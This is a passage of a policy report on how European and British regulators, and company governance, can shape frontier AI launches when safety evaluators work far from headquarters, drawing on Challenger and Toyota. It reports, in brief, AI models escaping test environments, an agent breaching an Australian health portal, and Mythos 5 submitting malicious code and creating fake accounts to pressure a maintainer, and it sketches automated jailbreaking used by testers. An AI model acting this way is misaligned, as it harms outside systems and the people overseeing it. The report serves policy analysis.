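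The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. Under the original Act, the office supervised systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and the Claude app. Its officials can now enter the business premises of a company under its supervision, copy records, ask staff to explain documents and facts, and record the answers. They can also seal the building during an inspection and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate.

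Inspectors can enter premises only in the EU. They could question Anthropic's commercial and policy staff in Paris, but not its researchers in London or Zurich.

### Who inside the company must answer for the risk?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, suggests how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the amended law, such codes don't create a legal presumption of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach.

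Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. A board committee or other suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risk. Senior executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for managing it and responding to incidents. Another executive supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the arrangement is adequate.

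The code's model separates the executive who builds the product from the one who monitors its risks, which should help an evaluator. If a product manager dismisses the hospital flaw, the evaluator can take it to a senior person who isn't responsible for the launch. But the code doesn't require that person to have a veto, and both executives can work in San Francisco.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough staff, money, computing power and information. It says that in a healthy risk culture, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and risk assessors are independent enough to be unbiased. A company that routinely ignored its London evaluators would fit this description poorly. But the AI Office would find it hard to prove from documents that the evaluators were ignored, because most companies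 can show that staff were allowed to comment.

OpenAI has divided responsibility for compliance between two companies. OpenAI OpCo, in the United States, is responsible for California's law, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the EU code. The Irish company's directors and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board both receive material changes to OpenAI's governance framework "for oversight". This gives the AI Office a European board to question. But this arrangement doesn't show that the Irish directors have ever changed a launch, or that they see a model's test results early enough to do so.

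Signatories must also generally give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they launch the model in the EU. This report may be the most practical way for the evaluator to use European regulation to influence the launch from inside the company. If it includes her test, the executives approving the launch know that a regulator will read about the flaw and may ask what they did about it. If they leave the test out, they risk misleading the regulator.

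### Models used only inside the company

Whether the AI Act applies to internal deployment in California is uncertain and probably depends on what the company later does with the model.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers have argued that this puts the summer's incidents beyond the AI Office's reach, because the models involved were being tested. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describing the Act as "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. The Act fits poorly when an unreleased model attacks a real company.

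The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. Its argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because the Act requires developers to assess risks that arise from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar case against OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

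If a lab trained a model in California, used it for a year to write code and run experiments, and never offered it to anyone in Europe, the Commission would have difficulty showing that the lab had placed the model on the EU market. The Act's preamble gives the Commission one argument, because it treats purely internal use as outside the rules only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. If the model ran the safety filters for a chatbot sold in Europe, for example, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to that service, though no court has decided the point.

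OpenAI's framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent human oversight. That wording closely follows California's SB 53, which explicitly requires large developers to deal with this risk from internal use. Because California's law is clearer on this point than the EU's, it gives a researcher worried about an internal model a better legal argument.

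The EU also has trouble learning about internal incidents. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Office could not yet impose fines at that time. A company might be more careful now, but the office still relies heavily on companies to report what happens inside them.

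### When a local office counts under privacy law

Data-protection regulators have had powers over AI companies for longer and have used them more. Under the GDPR, a company with offices in several EU countries can deal mainly with one national regulator, in the country of its "main establishment". This is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if a different EU office makes the decisions about why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to have them carried out, that office is the main establishment.

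The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, issued an opinion on this rule in February 2024. It concluded that a company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if that office makes the decisions and can have them carried out. If the company makes those decisions in California, it has no main establishment in the EU and loses its right to a single lead regulator. Each national regulator can then act against it separately.

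France's regulator, the CNIL, had already applied the rule to Google. In May 2018 two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, complained about how Google obtained consent for personalised advertising when people set up an Android phone. Google argued that the Irish regulator should handle the case because its European headquarters was in Dublin. The CNIL found that the Irish office, despite having thousands of staff, had no decision-making power over the data processing. It therefore kept the case and on 21 January 2019 fined Google €50 million for giving users unclear information and failing to obtain valid consent.

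The next day, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, a change it had already announced. It appealed against the fine, and France's highest administrative court upheld the CNIL's decision in June 2020.

The CNIL distinguished between an office's size and its power to make decisions, as research on multinational companies does. The rule also gives companies an unusual incentive to move some of that power to Europe, because Google can deal with a single privacy regulator only if it gives someone in Dublin real power over European data. The AI Act creates no such incentive for model releases. The AI Office is already the only regulator for general-purpose models, so a company gains nothing under that law by letting a European office decide.

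### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so no lead regulator could take over the case and Italy could act alone. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

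Service resumed on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added clearer privacy notices, an age confirmation step, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Three days earlier, it had introduced a setting that let users everywhere turn off chat history, which kept conversations held with the history off out of training. OpenAI didn't describe the setting as a response to Italy, but the timing suggests that the dispute at least sped up its release.

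In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign in Italy. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The 2023 interruption therefore changed the product more than the fine did.

By the time of the fine, OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, and the Italian authority passed the file to the Irish regulator to look into any continuing breaches. Opening a European office had simplified OpenAI's position. In 2023 any national regulator could have blocked ChatGPT in its own country, but from February 2024 OpenAI could argue that they should normally let the Irish regulator take the lead.

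A regulator has less power over a company that is willing to leave its market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data, but DeepSeek had no local office that the authority could pressure and no planned European launch that it could delay.

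### Bard, Meta AI and Grok in Ireland

Google planned to launch its Bard chatbot in the EU in mid-June 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, giving users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

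Bard is the clearest case of a European regulator changing a release decision, because the plan, the objection and the delay are all public. But the delay lasted only about a month, and Bard was already available in around 180 other countries and territories.

Meta's case lasted longer. The company planned to start training its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024, but it paused on 14 June at the Irish regulator's request. It also held back its Meta AI assistant, arguing that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. The assistant reached the EU in March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States. Meta started training on European posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. By then the regulator had got it to give users more notice, simplify the form for objecting, and add measures to remove identifying details.

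In May 2024, the social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power. X agreed to suspend the practice within days, and in September it permanently committed not to use the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. Grok remained available. The regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

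In January 2026, users were making sexualised images of real people with Grok, and X restricted the feature worldwide. The EU was pressing X at the time, but so were authorities in Britain, California and several Asian countries. The Irish regulator did not open its inquiry into the images until February. In its July amendments, the EU banned systems that can make such images unless they have adequate protections against this use.

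### Changed worldwide, changed in Europe, or only late?

| Case | Interruption in Europe | Change in Europe | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Four weeks, in Italy only | Privacy notices, age step, objection form | Chat-history setting, possibly because of Italy |
| Bard, 2023 | About one month | More information and user controls | None documented |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Eleven months for training | More notice, simpler objections | None documented |
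| Grok, 2024 | None for users | Some European posts excluded from training | None documented |

In all four cases the regulators did more than delay a release in Europe, but the changes they obtained were mostly to notices, forms and training data. None of the regulators asked whether the model could help a hacker or deceive its developers, because privacy law gave them little reason to. The cases are therefore good evidence that a European regulator can hold up a launch, but weak evidence that it can improve a model's safety.

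Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has argued that EU rules spread beyond Europe, which she named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Big companies don't want to lose the EU market, and making one product to the strictest standard is often cheaper than making two. Microsoft, for example, extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI and predicted that parts of the EU's rules would probably spread.

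The theory works only where a company can't easily separate its European product from the rest. A lab can block European users by changing its website, so a ban on launching there need not affect anyone else. Training is much harder to separate by region. Few companies would want to train a second flagship model for Europe, so if the AI Office required a company to train its model to refuse certain attacks, customers in Texas would probably get the same model. A classifier lies in between, since the company could run it only on requests from European users.

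Tests are likely to spread more easily than any of these. If the AI Office insisted on a test of attacks on hospital systems, executives in San Francisco would also learn the result and would find it hard to ignore when deciding on the American launch. Under the governance framework OpenAI uses for both California and the EU, it cannot deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and there is no exception for customers outside Europe. That may be due as much to California's law as to the AI Act.

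Companies have often delayed or withheld releases in the EU while going ahead elsewhere. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but in the EU only in late February 2025. Anthropic opened the Claude website to users in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and to those in the EU in May 2024. Regulation may not have caused the last two delays, and Sora was also late in Britain. Both cases still show that a lab can launch a product at home months before it launches in the EU.

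A Europe-only delay still changes the deployment decision, and it could matter a lot to an evaluator worried about European hospitals. But it would not remove the danger, because an attacker outside Europe could still use the model against those hospitals.

### Does it help to have safety researchers nearby?

Having safety researchers in the EU would not give the AI Office any more legal authority over a model. The AI Act applies to Anthropic because it sells Claude in the EU, and would still apply if the company closed every European office. An office does matter under the GDPR, but one with a safety team would count as the company's main establishment only if it also decided how the company uses personal data.

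Having safety researchers nearby could still help regulators learn more. Inspectors who find only sales staff at an office will learn little about how the company tested a model. If an evaluator worked there, they could ask her which attacks she tried, what she recommended and when colleagues in San Francisco replied. Her emails could also contain a dated warning and a record of how the launch plan changed, which outsiders usually don't have. Regulators can get some of the same evidence through remote requests, but the company chooses who drafts the answers.

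That advantage is mostly theoretical while most of the researchers are in London, where EU officials can't inspect their offices. Moving a team from London to Dublin would expose it to inspection, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against it.

The AI Office could gain more by hiring safety researchers from satellite offices. It has the right to the same access to a model as the company's own employees, and it needs staff who know where to look. An evaluator who had been overruled in London could join the office in Brussels and request access to the company's next model before its European launch, which the company would find harder to ignore than her last internal report.

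## What can Britain and other host countries do without such powers?

Britain has no law that lets ministers block or delay an AI model because it is dangerous. Its regulators can act against particular uses of a model. Its AI Security Institute also tests many models before launch, but only if the companies agree. Those tests have led companies to change their safeguards. In September 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly withheld new models from the institute, and ministers had to negotiate to keep its access.

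### The missing law and the cyber bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had planned a short bill requiring those companies to hand over models for the institute to test. They postponed it, partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

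Parliament has still not passed such a law. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Officials have no legal right to obtain a model and no power to stop its deployment, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. The MPs also found that whistleblowers have too little protection, which directly affects London's safety researchers.

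The nearest thing Britain has to a frontier AI law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October 2026, and accounts of its reach differ. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that the amendment could apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and penalise it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of helping the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats.

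Both accounts could be right, since ministers often take broad powers for narrow purposes. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry, so the labs probably won't have new duties until then. Even on Smith's reading, the power depends on a British service using a company's models. So it might give officials some influence over the next version of Claude, but it is poorly suited to a new lab with no British customers yet.

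The bill would help hospitals more than it would help the London evaluator who found a way to attack them. According to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, ministers could direct organisations to take specific steps during a major cyber incident, such as monitoring a network more closely or temporarily isolating it. Once attacks had begun, ministers could order a British hospital to disconnect its record system, which might protect patients but would leave the model on sale.

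*Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would go further. It would allow regulations giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Parliament had not considered the proposal by June, and in November the committee still noted the lack of a power to stop deployment. The proposal would have limited effect on models that American labs run mainly on servers in the United States.

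### What existing regulators can stop

Several British regulators can restrict an AI product for reasons within their own fields.

| Regulator | When it can act | Strongest measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection regulator | A company uses personal data unlawfully | Order to stop using the data; fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom, for online services | A chatbot within the Online Safety Act fails to protect users | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue; court order to block access |
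| Competition and Markets Authority | A company with entrenched market power harms competition | Rules on its conduct; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | A company sells AI software as a medical device | Removal from the British market |

The data-protection regulator has come closest to changing a deployment. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for failing to properly assess the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain. The chatbot stayed online while Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

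In June 2024, the regulator also got Meta to pause its plans to train AI on British users' posts. Meta resumed them in September after making it easier for users to object, eight months before it started such training in the EU.

Ofcom's powers over a chatbot depend on what the chatbot does. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search several websites, or that let users share AI-generated material with each other. This left out some private conversations with chatbots, and in February 2026 ministers promised to close the gap. The competition authority's powers are also limited. In October 2025 it gave Google a special status that allows closer regulation of its search business, including AI-generated answers in search results, but not of the Gemini assistant.

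None of these regulators is responsible for checking whether a new model can break into a hospital's computer systems. They could delay a British launch if the company had also mishandled personal data, for example, but an evaluator can't rely on that coincidence.

### How the AI Security Institute works

The institute can look for the kind of flaw the evaluator found. It has more than 100 technical specialists in London, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google. A company that chooses to cooperate gives them access to a model, often before its launch. The specialists attack the model, tell the company what they found, and may attack it again after the company tries to fix the problem.

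The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes one such test. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice.

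The institute also measures what a model can do. In April it tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had already decided to restrict access, so the published results can't have caused that decision, though the testers may have shared some of them privately beforehand.

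There is better evidence that the institute has influenced safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response. Anthropic wrote the same month that British and American government testers had found a jailbreak serious enough to make it redesign part of its safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, and their staff might have found the same flaws later, but they are still among the clearest public examples of people in London affecting how American labs deploy their models.

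A company's own London researchers may benefit from this. If the institute independently finds the hospital flaw, executives in San Francisco hear about it from a government as well as from an employee. The institute could also find it first, and then the employee's report might add little.

The institute can't require a company to fix anything or wait for its results. Its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times, and they share much of their work only with companies and certain government agencies. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company followed the institute's advice. Testing can also miss flaws. The institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June, but a researcher at Amazon soon found the jailbreak that led to the American export order.

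### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

British lawmakers had already seen how hard it is to enforce a voluntary promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk assessment and public reporting. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, until several weeks later. The first version of the card was short and gave little detail about outside testing.

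In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments on testing and transparency. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the institute had been among the model's outside testers.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version experimental and said it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could already use it, so the lawmakers had good reason to want the safety information before then.

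The wording of the commitments also helped Google. Companies were to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks, "if at all". The commitments also mentioned evaluations by a company's "home government", which for Google is the US government. Britain, a host country, had no specific right under the commitments to test the model first, and the lawmakers could do little more than complain publicly.

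### Mythos 5.1 and the American review

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the institute access beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not publicly explained why.

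The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with the company and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week. So Mythos 5.1 could have been an exception.

That became less likely three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. An American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

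Under this policy, the institute can still examine a model before launch if the American tests finish early, as it did with Astra. But British testers go second, so a company with a fixed launch date may leave them only a weekend for testing, or no time. The White House request may also explain what happened to Mythos 5.1, but this is a guess that neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed.

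Anthropic could also have had security concerns. During the institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm and that the institute has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Anthropic's models had also attacked outside systems during tests for the company, so the incident doesn't show that the institute was unusually careless. There is no public evidence that the incident affected Anthropic's decision.

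Reactions differed mainly over how much Britain should depend on American goodwill. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said any British AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought that withholding Mythos 5.1 set a worrying precedent for safety because the AI Security Institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and artists' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

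British ministers spent the following weeks trying to protect the institute's access. They raised it with AI developers at a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, and with officials at the United Nations in New York. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He did not say that any company had promised to wait for the results, and it is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic introduced it in November.

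On the same day, Narayan urged AI companies to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he added. An overruled researcher in London could quote this to her managers, but they would not break any British law by ignoring it.

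### Britain and the June export order

The export order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already tested Britain's influence in Washington. Accounts conflict on whether the British government sought an exemption. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a Telegraph report that Downing Street spent a weekend lobbying for one and that a source close to President Trump gave it "zero chance". That source had an interest in making the White House look firm, so the remark is weak evidence of what British officials requested.

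Britain received no visible special treatment. When the US government partly relaxed the order, the organisations it allowed to use Mythos 5 were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). British users got Fable 5 back only when everyone else did. Chatham House warned that restricting foreign safety institutes' access also deprives governments of evidence they would need in a shared crisis.

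Narayan argued that the order showed Britain needs its own AI capability. The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI developers, but that is far too little to build a rival to Claude or GPT. For at least several years, British safety testing will probably depend on models that Washington can withdraw.

### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint a domestic representative if they exceed certain thresholds for revenue or Korean users. The representative deals with the government on the company's safety duties, including those for the most powerful models.

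South Korea can therefore hold a company responsible without hosting any of its researchers. A representative gives Korean officials someone to contact about a dangerous model, but has no right to veto a launch in California. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the rule puts little financial pressure on companies.

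Australia's experience shows that having a contact isn't enough. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had announced plans for a Sydney office in 2025, but Australia evidently still didn't get a prompt warning.

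Britain could be in a similar position. Narayan has promised to consider how companies should report AI incidents and near misses under the cyber bill. Such reports would come too late to influence the launch of the model involved, but they could affect whether the company keeps it in use and how it releases the next one.

### Does an office give the host country bargaining power?

So far, hosting the labs' offices has not given Britain dependable access to their models. Anthropic was greatly expanding its London office when it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave the institute Astra but reportedly held back Sol and Luna less than a month later, and no change in its London plans could explain the difference. The White House's request is a much better explanation.

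The government's wish to attract offices has probably weakened its position. The postponed 2025 bill is the clearest evidence. Ministers' voluntary agreement with OpenAI that July also combined business and safety, covering possible investment in British data centres, growth at the London office and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. A minister who wants all of these from one company has a reason not to complain loudly about a missing safety test. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government still struggling in October to agree how far its rules should go.

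This caution may be excessive. The labs come to London largely for its researchers, many of whom would not move abroad just because their employer had to submit a model for testing. Britain could also apply a testing law to any company that sells there, as the EU does, so a lab could not escape it by closing its London office.

A more realistic threat is that companies would launch later in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. She attributes the delays to regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, and the EU's figure was only four percentage points higher. A narrow British testing law might therefore cause few extra delays, though the comparison can't separate the effects of regulation from those of language,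 market size or privacy rules.

Britain also has some power as a customer. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government floated a ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers. If ministers adopted the ban and applied it to AI, they could make hospital and energy contracts depend on independent testing, which would give executives a commercial reason to wait for the institute's results. This would work best for products built for British public services and least well for a model like Mythos, which British banks and agencies want for their own defence.

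No British law could remove the conflict with Washington. If the US government forbids a lab to share a model, the lab can't satisfy both countries, and it is likely to obey the one where its executives live. So Britain's best argument for early access is probably that its tests are useful to the Americans. Government funding for the British institute comes to £360 million, while the American centre will receive about $10 million this year. The figures may cover different periods, but the British institute is clearly better funded. If the US government expanded its own centre, that advantage would shrink, and British testers might have to wait longer for their turn.

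## How have other industries handled safety staff who sit far from the decision?

Other industries have often, but not always, handled safety staff who work far from the decision badly. Engineers in Utah failed to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and Toyota's American staff failed to get a prompt recall in 2009. But NASA engineers at several distant centres got a shuttle launch delayed in 2009. Regulators of medicines and banks have since tried to solve the problem by law, by requiring a safety officer close to the regulator or making distant executives personally answerable.

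### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in Utah, using rubber O-rings to seal the joints between the sections of each booster. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and the shuttle flew from Kennedy Space Center in Florida. On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

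According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns in a teleconference with Marshall and Kennedy the evening before the launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

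The engineers' best evidence came from the coldest flight, in January 1985, when hot gas leaked past the main seals and left long arcs of jet-black grease in both boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked, and Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't, because he still didn't have the data on how cold rubber springs back that he had been trying to get since October.

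In the economists' terms, he had hard evidence of past damage but only an opinion about what would happen at 26°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had, in effect, a veto as long as its managers stood by their recommendation.

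Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

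Normally, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that Marshall's reaction had led his team to look instead for proof that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The same evidence can justify a delay if staff must prove safety and a launch if they must prove failure, so an evaluator needs to know in advance which standard executives will apply. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

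### What part did distance play?

Distance made the engineers' case harder to follow. The participants could hear but not see each other, and Thiokol faxed its charts, some of them handwritten. After an earlier call that day, one Marshall manager thought Thiokol had recommended a delay, while his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised questions.

The most damaging effect came during Thiokol's private discussion. Every site muted its line, so NASA's managers did not hear Boisjoly and Thompson object. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. William Lucas, Marshall's director, later testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

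But one opponent, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, was in the room with NASA's managers. He argued with Mulloy and Reinartz during the private discussion and again after the call. They told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. His experience suggests that moving the London evaluator to San Francisco would not help much if the people she met there had already made up their minds.

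Inside NASA, Jesse Moore, who had the final say on the launch, and Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, never heard about Thiokol's objections because Reinartz had decided not to tell them. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would collect the used boosters from rough seas, but did not mention the seals. Moore and Aldrich also didn't know that Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of seal damage, for six flights in a row.

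The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. But in her 1996 history of the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that both organisations had come to accept damaged seals as normal after years of safe flights with them. If she was right, direct access to Moore might not have been enough to stop the launch, because his own experts would have told him that the risk was familiar.

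The commission's explanation suggests that an AI company should send the evaluator's own written recommendation to the executives who decide, along with any changes her managers make to it. Vaughan's explanation suggests that the company should agree before testing begins on which results would stop a launch, so that staff don't gradually come to accept worse ones.

### A shuttle launch that engineers delayed

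In November 2008, a small piece broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas on the shuttle Endeavour. The flight ended safely, but engineers worried that a fragment could puncture a pipe on a later flight. NASA planned to launch Discovery, which used the same kind of valve, on 12 February 2009.

Specialists at several NASA centres tested how likely a valve on the shuttle Discovery was to crack and what damage a broken-off fragment could do. On 20 February, after a review of more than 13 hours at Kennedy, managers decided they still didn't know enough to launch. Marshall staff then helped find a way to detect tiny cracks that earlier inspections had missed, which let NASA choose valves without such cracks. Discovery flew safely on 15 March.

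This case passes the counterfactual test for influence better than most, because NASA had a public launch date before the distant engineers raised their concerns. Those concerns led NASA to delay the launch while they investigated, even though many people wanted to keep the original date. The delay doesn't prove that Discovery would otherwise have crashed.

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave engineering and safety staff their own chains of command, separate from that of the managers responsible for the schedule. An engineer whose project manager disagreed could appeal through that separate chain. The engineers also had weeks to run tests, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening before the Challenger launch, and they could propose a way to fly instead of only arguing against it.

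### Toyota's American staff and the sticky pedal

Toyota's U.S. staff had less power than Thiokol's managers, because they could not stop anything. Until at least February 2010, a quality group in Japan decided whether to recall cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota admitted was accurate. The group's California branch formally belonged to a Kentucky subsidiary, but in practice its staff reported to Japan.

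Two faults could make Toyota's cars accelerate unintentionally. A loose or badly fitting floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, as happened in a crash near San Diego that killed four people on 28 August 2009. A plastic part in some pedals could also make them stick. Around the day of the crash, the Californian branch sent a memo to Japan describing a sticky pedal in an Arizona car as "critical". Twelve days later, an employee of Toyota's American sales company listed 39 more possible cases and gave the problem the highest priority.

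Toyota's engineers reproduced the sticky pedal fault on 17 September, and on 5 October they told the supplier to start changing the pedals for new American cars. On 21 October, engineers and the leaders of the recall group cancelled the change. They had American staff tell the factories orally and put nothing in writing, so that the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), would not find out. Toyota recalled about 2.3 million cars for the fault the following January.

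Moore never heard Thiokol's warning before Challenger flew. At Toyota, the people who decided on recalls had received the warning from the United States and confirmed the fault, so better communication would not have solved the problem. Once headquarters understands a danger and chooses to hide it, safety staff's remaining options are mostly outside the company.

In response to European complaints, Toyota had already changed the pedals in new European cars in spring 2009, but it did not recall the cars already on the road. AI companies may likewise find it easier to accept a distant team's advice about the next model than about one that customers are using.

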